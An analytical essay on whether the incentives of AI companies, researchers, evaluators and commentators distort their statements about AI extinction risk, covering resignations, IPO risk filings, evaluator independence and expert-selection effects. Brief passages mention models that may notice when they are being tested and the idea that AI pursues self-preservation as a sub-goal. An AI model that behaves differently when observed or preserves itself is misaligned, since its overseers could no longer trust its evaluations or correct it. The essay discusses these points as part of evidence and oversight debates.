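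The idea that companies use warnings about extinction to distract from present harms fits the facts less well. Amodei's essay also warns of cyberattacks and economic disruption. In May 2026, Anthropic's Chris Olah said AI might displace human labour "at very large scale", while Altman said a jobs apocalypse was unlikely, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). A company trying to distract from near-term harms would be unlikely to warn of mass unemployment. The two companies also sell similar products but gave opposite messages, so commercial interest can't fully explain what their leaders say.

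### Are outsiders as worried?

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) gives three replies to the claim that AI companies' warnings are marketing. Alexander is a blogger who has long taken AI risk seriously, and he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI catastrophe, with the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo.

Alexander first replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. He describes them as mostly academics with no company affiliation. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning.

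This is good evidence that people without AI shares also worry about AI. It doesn't show that outsiders are as worried as insiders, because the survey figures cover the whole sample and don't compare company staff with academics. The respondents also didn't endorse Hubinger's claim, which was about everyone dying within ten years. Hinton is an imperfect example of an outsider, since he worked at Google until 2023.

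The LEAP panel compared industry experts with other experts and found few differences, but it did not compare their views on extinction, and it had few members from the top labs. The July letter is another rough guide to opinion inside the companies. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed it, and guessed that this was 8 to 10% of the leading labs' staff. That would mean a total staff of about 14,000 to 17,000, at least nine in ten of whom did not sign. Some of them will have disagreed with the letter, and others may have been afraid to sign or never seen it. A person could also sign it without expecting extinction.

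Some insiders think the fears are overblown. The BBC spoke to several people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, in a report summarised by the Albanian-language site Mesazhi. Some answered questions about the warnings with "Lol" or "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the alarm was exaggerated because it came with so little detail and evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind before founding a safety research company, said more mildly that people in the industry have discussed the idea for years and did not suddenly discover it in September.

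A handful of interviews can't show how common these views are, but they do contradict the claim in Coxon's resignation post that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Some builders do believe this, while others find the idea funny.

### Beliefs older than the companies

Alexander next replies that the leaders who warn about AI now were doing so before they had anything to sell. On 27 October 2013, Amodei took part in a long debate about the risks of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. At the time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, and Amodei did not work in technology. In 2016, he and Paul Christiano helped write an influential paper on AI safety, which Chivers (2026) mentions in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

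In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise the company on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed to executives that a coalition of AI labs might prevent a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley later told the New Yorker, which Alexander quotes, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. If Hedley remembers this correctly, then nine years before the share sale, at least one executive thought a plan much like Amodei's looked bad for business.

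So it's hard to believe that Amodei invented his fears for investors. But this argument shows only that he is sincere. Someone who was already worried in 2013 didn't become worried by working with today's models, and that earlier worry may have shaped how they interpreted everything since.

Founders may also be a selected group. Suppose 1,000 engineers could start an AI company, and 50 of them believe that AI will be both immensely powerful and very dangerous. A fifth of those 50 start a company because they want careful people to get there first, and 1% of the other engineers also start one. That makes 10 founders who hold this view and about 10 who don't. About half of the founders would then hold a view that only 5% of the engineers share, whether or not it is correct.

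The belief that advanced AI is dangerous in the wrong hands is convenient for someone who wants to build it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were concerned about safety. Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon accused Anthropic of racing to build superintelligence because it believes it is the only responsible lab.

We can learn more from a leader's change of mind than from a long-held belief. Amodei writes that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, when AI models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He says he has since changed his mind because of AI's growing part in building its own successors and the Hugging Face hack. Readers can look into both reasons themselves, unlike a feeling he has had since 2013.

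Another way to test the marketing explanation is to compare what company leaders say in public with what they say in private. If they exaggerate to sell, they should sound calmer in private. Coxon reports the opposite in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), writing that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately. His old job qualified him to speak about this more than about anything else in his testimony, but it is one person's account of conversations he chose to mention.

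### Would a plot backfire?

Alexander's last reply is that such a corporate plot would be "incredibly dumb". The newsletter Big Technology makes the case in more detail. AI is already unpopular in the United States, and politicians seized on the September warnings to call for hearings and pauses. Pauses would slow the growth that AI companies need to justify their valuations. Hubinger also admitted that Anthropic has no plan for making superintelligence safe, which would be an odd claim to use as marketing.

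Investors may not like the warnings either. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road Research says they have reason to ask whether misbehaving models will stop AI companies from growing, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic was still seeking twice its previous valuation, but its revenue had also grown twelvefold in 2025, so the higher valuation doesn't show that the warnings helped.

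A warning that puts people off can still be marketing, because companies run bad campaigns and a warning can harm the industry while helping the company that gives it. New rules would apply to every AI company, but the reputation for honesty would go mainly to the one that spoke up. In its share-sale documents, Anthropic presents the sale itself as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The backfire argument is therefore strong against the idea that the whole industry is conspiring, but weaker against the idea that Anthropic benefits from being known as the worried company.

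### Who profits from reassurance

The same questions apply to people who say there is little to fear. Jensen Huang would lose chip sales in a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg would also have a great deal to lose, since Meta projected at least $125 billion of capital spending on AI for 2026. Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion.

LeCun passes the test of early conviction about as well as Amodei does. He was already dismissing fears of an AI takeover in 2019, long before he founded AMI Labs, although he worked for Facebook at the time. Huang is harder to test because he has run Nvidia since 1993, which leaves no earlier period to compare. Outsiders partly support his 0% estimate for the years to 2030, because the median LEAP expert also thought a catastrophe by then very unlikely if progress is slow. But that evidence comes from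 the panel, and Huang's own statement doesn't strengthen it.

Reassurance also costs these speakers nothing when they give it. If they are wrong, the bill arrives later and goes mostly to other people.

Critics can easily find a financial motive after the fact, whether a company warns about AI or reassures people. They call Anthropic's warnings hype and say Nvidia's reassurances are meant to protect its sales. Both charges may be true, but a listener who discounts both companies' statements for this reason has still learned nothing about the risk.

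### What each warning cost

A better way to sort the evidence is by what it cost the speaker.

| Evidence | Cost to the speaker | Who might do it even if the risk were low |
|---|---|---|
| Resigning and giving up shares | Possibly millions of dollars | Someone convinced by weak arguments, or with good prospects elsewhere |
| Holding back a model or a share sale | Revenue, and ground lost to rivals | A company that fears lawsuits or bad publicity |
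| Warning by name while employed | Some risk to the job | Staff whose bosses say the same |
| Listing risks for investors | Perhaps some buyers | Any company with careful lawyers |
| Speaking anonymously | Almost nothing | Anyone, including a person with a grudge |
| Giving speeches and writing essays | Little | A leader who gains by seeming responsible |

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a *non-disparagement* clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Alexander writes that this could have cost him $2 million in shares. The loss he expected when he refused is what matters, whether or not OpenAI ever took the shares away. Coxon also probably gave up millions, in Alexander's estimate, though he may recover some of it, since public critics of AI companies can get book deals and new jobs. He also gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, according to Gizmodo's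 *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*. He evidently wanted a large audience, but so would anyone who believed what he says he believes.

Coxon's sacrifice is strong evidence that he was worried, but weak evidence that he knew something the public did not. When CNN asked him how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face hack, which had been in the news for weeks. Ball says he could have told the same story himself.

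Other people have resigned for different reasons, so their resignations need sorting before anyone adds them up. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) counted at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns by June 2025. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, said in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over a deal with the Pentagon, according to NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans*. Neither complaint is a forecast of extinction. The news is also unlikely to cover engineers who leave because the talk of doom seems silly to them.

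The risk of speaking out while employed depends on the employer. Hubinger works for a chief executive who gives similar warnings, so giving his estimate was perhaps less daring than it looked. Neel Nanda of DeepMind said on frominside.ai that the chance of extinction was at least 10%, and "ridiculously high". He and the other speakers insisted that their concerns were sincere and not marketing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. That assurance is weak evidence, since a marketer would give it too. Palisade also chose whom to film, so the speakers may not be representative.

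The risk of dismissal makes a warning more credible only if the speaker is aware of it, so the three dismissals alone don't make the researchers' earlier warnings more credible. Before OpenAI dismissed him, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and "very happy that I'm allowed to say" so. He seems to have thought that his criticism didn't put his job at risk.

US law requires companies to disclose risks before they sell shares to the public, and leaving a risk out can cost more than including it. Anthropic's warnings to investors are therefore not necessarily a confession. Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of them. Comparing Anthropic's filing with that of SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is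 more useful than noting that Anthropic lists risks at all. Risks fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's public filing, or 28%, against about 38 of 277 in SpaceX's, or 14%. Musk has also given a high estimate of the danger, so the difference in length can't simply reflect how worried the two leaders are.

Some details in an earlier draft are more telling than its phrase "existential risks to humanity". Anthropic conceded there that its models may notice when it is testing them, and that this significantly limits its ability to judge their safety. A company trying to pose as the safest supplier would be reluctant to disclose that.

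Amodei gave up little by writing his essay, and much of what he asks for depends on other companies or governments acting too. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, sums up the companies' version of pacing as "don't speed up a lot". Both Anthropic and OpenAI released new models in the month their leaders called for restraint. But OpenAI also held back a more powerful model after it did badly in safety tests, and Altman signalled that the company would delay its share sale because of safety risks. Those decisions deserve more weight than Altman's agreement with Amodei, even if fear of lawsuits played a part.

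### Why insiders may keep quiet

Most AI company employees have said nothing in public about extinction, but that doesn't mean they are all unworried. Their shares may be worth far more if the company goes public successfully, which gives them a reason to stay quiet. Those who sign a non-disparagement clause when they leave also give up the right to criticise the company. Outsiders then hear from the few who refused to sign and not from those who took the money and signed, whatever their views.

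Whistleblower laws generally protect people who report lawbreaking or a specific danger to an authority. They may not protect a researcher who posts a personal estimate of the probability of doom or discusses unreleased model designs with an outside expert. The companies' own rules on what staff may discuss are also unclear. Korbak, Balesni and Wang asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns.

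OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it. He thinks the company can reassure its staff only through actions that require sacrifice or are otherwise credible, such as setting clear rules and letting critics keep their jobs.

Sceptics may also have reasons to stay quiet. An employee who finds the idea of an AI catastrophe absurd has little to gain by saying so at a company whose chief executive calls it possible, and the BBC's most dismissive sources gave their views in private. An anonymous survey that asked all staff at several companies whether they expected one defined event by a set date could correct for both kinds of silence, if employees trusted it to stay anonymous.

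## What academics, campaigners and commentators stand to gain

People who leave an AI company give up a salary and sometimes shares, but they still have to earn a living. People who never worked for one have interests too. University researchers need grants and access to models, safety organisations need donors, and commentators need readers. To allow for these interests, a listener has to know which views each one favours and whether it changes what people conclude.

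### What sponsorship does to drug studies

The best evidence on whether funding affects findings comes from medicine, where many studies test whether a product works and report who paid. Cochrane is a network that reviews medical research. Its *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) gathered 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with studies that had other sponsors. A ratio of 1 in the table would mean no difference between the two groups.

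| What the studies reported | Industry-sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

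If 50 in every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 in every 100 sponsored ones would. This bias is real, but small enough that doctors can still learn something from a sponsored study. The interval for harms is too wide to support a conclusion.

The standard checks for poor methods did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of these checks, and better on blinding (keeping people in a trial from knowing who got which treatment). According to the University of Sydney (2017), where the review's senior author, Lisa Bero, worked, sponsors can influence a study earlier, by how they frame the question and design the trial. A company might, for example, test its drug against a weak competitor. A reader can therefore have reason to discount a sponsored study even after finding nothing wrong with it.

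Companies may also pay mainly for trials of drugs they already expect to work, which would raise the ratios without any bias. Bero called the evidence "definitive", but the review graded its quality as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions.

The size of the effect also varies by field, so the figure of 1.34 from medicine can't be assumed to apply to AI. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites an analysis of nutrition research in which studies fully funded by industry were seven times as likely to report favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions.

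### Academics

AI companies influence universities in several ways. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that those who stay in academia rely on corporate partnerships for computing power, which shapes the questions they ask. Companies can also shut out critics. Stanford HAI, a university institute, says leading companies' terms of service prohibit outside safety research, so researchers who do it risk a ban or a lawsuit.

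Some academics also work for companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that industries facing regulation tend to spread doubt. It examines an article by 17 authors on how evidence should guide AI policy, and reports that five of them had for-profit affiliations the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies.

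These ties give academics a reason not to offend companies, but not necessarily a reason to play down the risk. An academic who hopes to work with Anthropic, for example, loses little by sounding worried about AI.

Academics have other interests that don't involve companies. A researcher who studies AI catastrophe has a better case for a grant if catastrophe looks likely. *Expert Disagreement* says science is a good use of public money but notes that scientists are hardly the most objective judges of that, and the same goes for AI researchers who conclude that the world needs more AI research.

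Researchers also care about the standing of their own approach. Yann LeCun has long argued that the language models behind today's chatbots are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, and his company is trying another. If he is right, those models are less impressive and less frightening than their makers think. Geoffrey Hinton helped invent the methods behind them, and a technology powerful enough to threaten humanity would make his life's work more important. These interests could influence either man without his knowing it, and outsiders can't tell whether they do.

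Most measurements of industry's role in AI research concern how much it funds and who reads the results. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% of those with public or non-profit funding. Gnewuch and Ruas also cite an earlier finding that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in top AI journals had an author with financial ties to big technology companies. None of these figures shows that funding changed a paper's conclusions.

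In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature* and similar journals. Of these, 49% had an author who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

Ties were unusually common in research on why people share false headlines and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. The first subject puts responsibility on users and the second on companies, though Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't show that company money caused the difference.

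A company can shift a field by funding researchers whose existing interests suit it, even if none of them is dishonest. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) gives the example of tobacco companies that promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, but attention to it took some of the blame off cigarettes. An AI company could do something similar by paying for studies of how criminals misuse AI but not of how well companies secure their own models.

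No study seems to have compared what industry-funded and independent researchers conclude about AI risk, as the Cochrane papers did for drugs. Industry experts and other experts gave similar answers in the LEAP survey, which is some evidence against a large effect of funding. But the survey grouped people by their jobs, so an academic with a company grant counted as an academic.

### Safety organisations and researchers of present harms

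Many safety organisations depend on a few donors who already share their concern. Few publish enough detail to show how heavily, but the research group Epoch AI does. Its *Funders* page lists roughly $50.1 million in gifts with stated amounts, of which about $47.8 million, or 96%, came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

Epoch AI is a useful example partly because it measures AI progress rather than campaigning. It does not lobby, and it describes itself as neutral on whether AI progress is good. Its main donor worries about AI, but it also does paid work for AI companies and invests some of its money in AI and chip stocks, and these clients and investments do well when AI does. Epoch AI revealed only in December 2024 that OpenAI had supported its mathematics test, FrontierMath, according to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI*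 (2025).

Donors can create a selection effect that favours alarm without telling anyone what to say. If people who fear an AI catastrophe fund researchers who also fear one, those researchers can hire, publish and appear on television, while equally able researchers with other views do something else. An organisation founded to prevent a catastrophe would also struggle to announce that the danger was negligible, since it would then have to close or find another purpose, whereas Epoch AI could publish the same finding and continue its work.

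These are reasons to expect a bias, but nobody appears to have measured one. Concern about AI risk has certainly attracted money. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. AI systems became far more capable in between, so donors may have been responding to the evidence.

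People who study the harms AI already causes compete with safety organisations for headlines, hearings and grants. Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, told Ball that the September extinction warnings got huge coverage "because these kinds of things always do". A researcher who has spent years on fraud or biased software has reason to resent that coverage and to call extinction a distraction.

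The same researcher gains nothing by saying that AI is harmless. They have an incentive to rate extinction as less important and current harms as more important, so a listener should allow for both. Here too, there seems to be no study of whether competition for funds changes what these researchers find.

### Outside evaluators

Evaluators are organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Most need the companies' permission to test an unreleased model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four. By the evaluators' own standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

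METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but the companies give it access and a lot of free use of their models. METR has disclosed that this creates an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It also works in a building that hosts some AI company staff, and some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with AI company staff.

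Accenture has more ordinary commercial ties to Anthropic. Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one whose staff work inside the company they evaluate. Anthropic pays for this work directly, though it says pooled or government money would be better in the long run. Accenture has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses.

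Dependence on companies should make evaluators gentler towards them, but other interests give them reasons to be tougher. METR's stated mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, and its donors presumably share that concern. Evaluators would also gain from regulation. A commentary in Fortune (2026) predicts that a proposed US law, the FRONTIER Act, would turn independent verification into a field of its own.

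Dependence has affected a report in at least one documented case. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face hack at OpenAI. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, which also redacted non-public information. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators in after future incidents had shaped their judgement calls. This admission is easy to believe because evaluators gain nothing by making it, and it suggests that an evaluator's findings are a better guide than its tone.

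On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. They asked that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess and take no payment that depends on their findings. They also asked companies to admit several evaluators with different viewpoints, give them the same access as highly privileged staff, let them publish with only limited redactions, and not retaliate over unwelcome results. Accenture's promotion deal seems to conflict with the condition on other business. The forum speaks for evaluators, so it was also asking for better terms for its own members.

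In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Such notes are worth looking for in the reports. Because OpenAI chose its assessors, a criticism from them is more informative than a favourable finding.

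### Commentators, politicians and former staff

Commentators need an audience. Ball argues that predictions of doom or utopia will always get more clicks than descriptions of AI as a useful tool that also produces a lot of rubbish. If so, commentators have an incentive to take extreme views in either direction. But sceptical articles can grab attention too, and the headline of Ball's own includes the words "stupid, annoying distraction". Moderate commentary can also be commercial. Big Technology, a newsletter that criticises both the doom-mongers and those who call the warnings marketing, carries a sponsor's message and advertises its author's book.

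A reputation for consistency may matter more to commentators than any single sale. *Expert Disagreement* lists consistency among the things that bias experts, along with money, ideology and peer pressure. Yudkowsky and Soares would find it embarrassing to revise their estimate to 5% after writing a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone known for saying for ten years that AI is overhyped would also find it embarrassing to change their mind. Journalists face a similar pull when they choose whom to interview, because a researcher who resigns in fear is more newsworthy than one who stays at work unworried. It is not known how much these pressures change what commentators conclude about AI.

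Politicians want credit for their own policies. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all". The incidents were real, but the lawmakers had sponsored AI safety laws and wanted to show that such laws were necessary. President Trump has the opposite interest, since AI investment is helping to drive the economy and the stock market.

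Former staff can turn a warning into a new career, though Big Technology points out that this doesn't invalidate the warning. Fortune (2026) reports that Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after seven years and founded an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Kokotajlo and Page Hedley, who also worked at OpenAI, now run organisations concerned with AI's future and with AI standards.

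If a former employee warns about AI and later takes a new job, the job can't have motivated the warning unless they expected to get it. But the job can make the warning hard to take back, so their first statement is better evidence than their tenth, when their salary may depend on repeating it. Speaking fees are rarely public, so outsiders can't tell how large this incentive is. Former employees can also profit from optimism by starting their own AI companies.

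### When people with opposed interests agree

Even if everyone has an interest, those interests can still help in deciding whom to believe, because they differ. Nvidia has far more money at stake than a professor does, and the two may want the public to believe different things.

Some interests are also easier for outsiders to see than others. METR looks compromised partly because it discloses so much, and the social media papers show that a declaration of no competing interests can mean little. Anyone who trusts only people who declare no interests will end up rewarding those who don't disclose theirs.

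Differences in the direction of people's interests are the most useful, because a single interest can't explain why people on opposite sides of it agree. Suppose you give a claim about AI a 10% chance of being true, and two speakers endorse it. You think there is a 50% chance that both say what suits them. Otherwise, each judges the evidence separately and endorses the claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false.

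If the claim suits both speakers, both will endorse it 82% of the time when it is true and 52% when it is false. That likelihood ratio of about 1.6 raises your credence only to 15%. If the claim suits one speaker and hurts the other, they can't both be endorsing it because it suits them. Both will then endorse it 32% of the time when it is true and 2% when it is false, and that ratio of 16 raises your credence to 64%. The second result holds only if the speakers have no other interest in common and don't rely on the same faulty evidence.

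Three open letters from 2026 show how much signatories' interests matter. In July, Microsoft organised a letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia and Amazon. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs such models, and many of the others could build products on them, so the number of signatures adds little to the letter's case.

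The July letter from AI company staff is more informative, because the signatories worked for rivals. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that they included OpenAI's chief scientist, some of Anthropic's co-founders and vice presidents at Meta and Google. A slowdown might suit the companies already ahead, but that can't explain why John Schulman signed. He co-founded OpenAI, but left and started a smaller competitor, Thinking Machines. Still, the signatories all worked in the same industry, and they asked only for the option of slowing down.

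The evaluators' letter had a wider range of signatories. Hinton and Kokotajlo, who fear that AI could cause human extinction, signed it. So did Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of such forecasts, and Joy Buolamwini, whose Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against harms AI already causes. Many other signatories run evaluation organisations and could gain work from the letter, but these four compete for public attention and disagree about what deserves it.

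The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and several other companies had already called for embedded evaluators, so companies and critics agreed on the principle but disagreed over the terms, where the companies had more to lose. Reuters' sources say that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. The breadth of support for the letter is good evidence that outsiders need to check the companies' safety claims, but not evidence about the chance of extinction, since people who put that chance at 1% could sign as readily as people who put it at 50%.

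## How experts are selected and how surveys reach them

The expert opinions on AI risk that reach the public can be skewed even when everyone involved is honest and the experts have nothing to gain from their views. Those experts have chosen a field, agreed to answer someone's questions and fitted their views to the wording, and each step can favour some opinions over others.

### Who becomes an expert

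People who find an AI catastrophe plausible have a reason to study it, and people who find AI promising have a reason to build it, so each group leans one way before it gains any expertise. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, a forum post, describes how the best-informed opinions on a subject also tend to be the most affected by selection. For example, 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards belief in God, compared with 16% of all philosophers in the same survey, perhaps because believers are keener to study religion.

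This can happen even if everyone is perfectly rational and starts with the same beliefs and values. People come across different evidence by chance, and those it convinces see more reason to work on the subject.

Suppose 1,000 computer science students hear the case for expecting an AI catastrophe. It convinces 400 of them if the danger is real and 200 if it isn't. One in ten of the convinced students later specialises in AI risk, as does one in a hundred of the others. The convinced then make up 40 of the 46 specialists (87%) if the danger is real and 20 of the 28 (71%) if it isn't. Most specialists are convinced in both cases, so learning that a randomly chosen specialist is convinced is only weak evidence that the danger is real, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Learning the same about a randomly chosen student is stronger evidence, with a ratio of 2.

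The paradox implies only that a listener should learn little from the bare fact that most specialists in AI risk take it seriously. It doesn't imply that specialists are wrong or that ignorant people are a better guide, because the example stops on the specialists' first day. After that, they learn things that the other students don't, and some may change their minds. Their reasons and any changes of mind since they started are better evidence.

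Selection also affects how good each side's arguments sound. People who find the idea of an AI catastrophe absurd rarely spend years refuting it, so the most detailed arguments tend to come from the worried side, whether or not it is right. The post's author, who doesn't believe in homeopathy, expects a homeopath would sound more technically literate in a debate.

One commenter objected that rational people who know each other to be rational should eventually agree, which would cancel out the effect of luck. The author replied that researchers would first have to tell each other everything they believe, faster than they form new beliefs. Another commenter pointed out that physicists reliably agree once good evidence arrives, whatever drew them to a theory. That is a good reason to apply the paradox mainly to questions that evidence hasn't settled, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe,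 rather than to settled ones, such as whether a particular model can find software flaws.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that selection may favour optimists about what the technology can do among people who build AI. These optimists aren't necessarily less worried, because someone who expects AI to become very powerful may expect more harm as well as more good. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Academics in the sample were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading companies. This may be because company researchers have learned from unreleased models, or because people who expect explosive growth are more likely to join those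 companies.

### Does knowledge cause worry, or worry cause study?

An earlier survey raises the same problem about safety research. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew various technical terms. One was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as preserving themselves. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

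The experts least familiar with safety concepts were also the least worried. Among those less familiar with *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 41% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew the concept well.

The pattern is real but weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Familiarity therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion (the square of the correlation). Many people who didn't know the terms were also concerned, since 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

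Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research. If so, learning more would make them worry more. But experts who already worry may be more likely to read the literature. The survey tested knowledge of ideas from the safety literature and not of its critics' arguments, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

Recruitment may explain part of the pattern too. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also funded the survey. They knew the safety terms best and were the most worried, so recalculating the correlation without them would be useful.

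Field ran one small experiment to test whether knowledge causes worry. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is only mild evidence against the idea that knowledge causes worry, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, or about 22 for each text.

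A better test would be to admit students by lottery when a course on AI safety has more applicants than places, then ask both the admitted and the rejected applicants about AI risk a year later. If learning about AI risk makes people worry, the admitted students should be more worried than the rejected ones. If worry is instead what leads people to study AI risk, the two groups should end up equally worried, though applicants should already be more worried than their classmates before the course starts. The course would also have to teach the critics' best arguments, because otherwise the test would show only that one-sided teaching persuades people.

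### The AI Impacts surveys

Broad surveys of AI researchers avoid some of this selection, because most of them didn't enter the field out of concern about catastrophe. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four such surveys since 2016.

For the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. They received 2,778 answers, a response rate of 15%. On one question, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5%.

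Critics suspected that researchers worried about AI had been more eager to take part in the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the survey alongside Effective Altruism's growing focus on AI as a threat to humanity. Open Philanthropy helped fund both the survey and LEAP.

Grace answers the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received about $50. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few sceptics can have left when they reached the questions about extinction. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The median estimate was also 5% among people who had thought about the subject little or very little, and they are unlikely to have responded because they felt strongly about it.

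This is a strong reply to the charge that activists produced the 5% figure, but it also makes the figure less useful as expert opinion. Someone who can't remember thinking about a subject has little to base a number on, and may write 5% to mean "unlikely, but who knows". The survey is therefore good evidence that concern about AI extends beyond a small circle, but much weaker evidence about how large the risk is.

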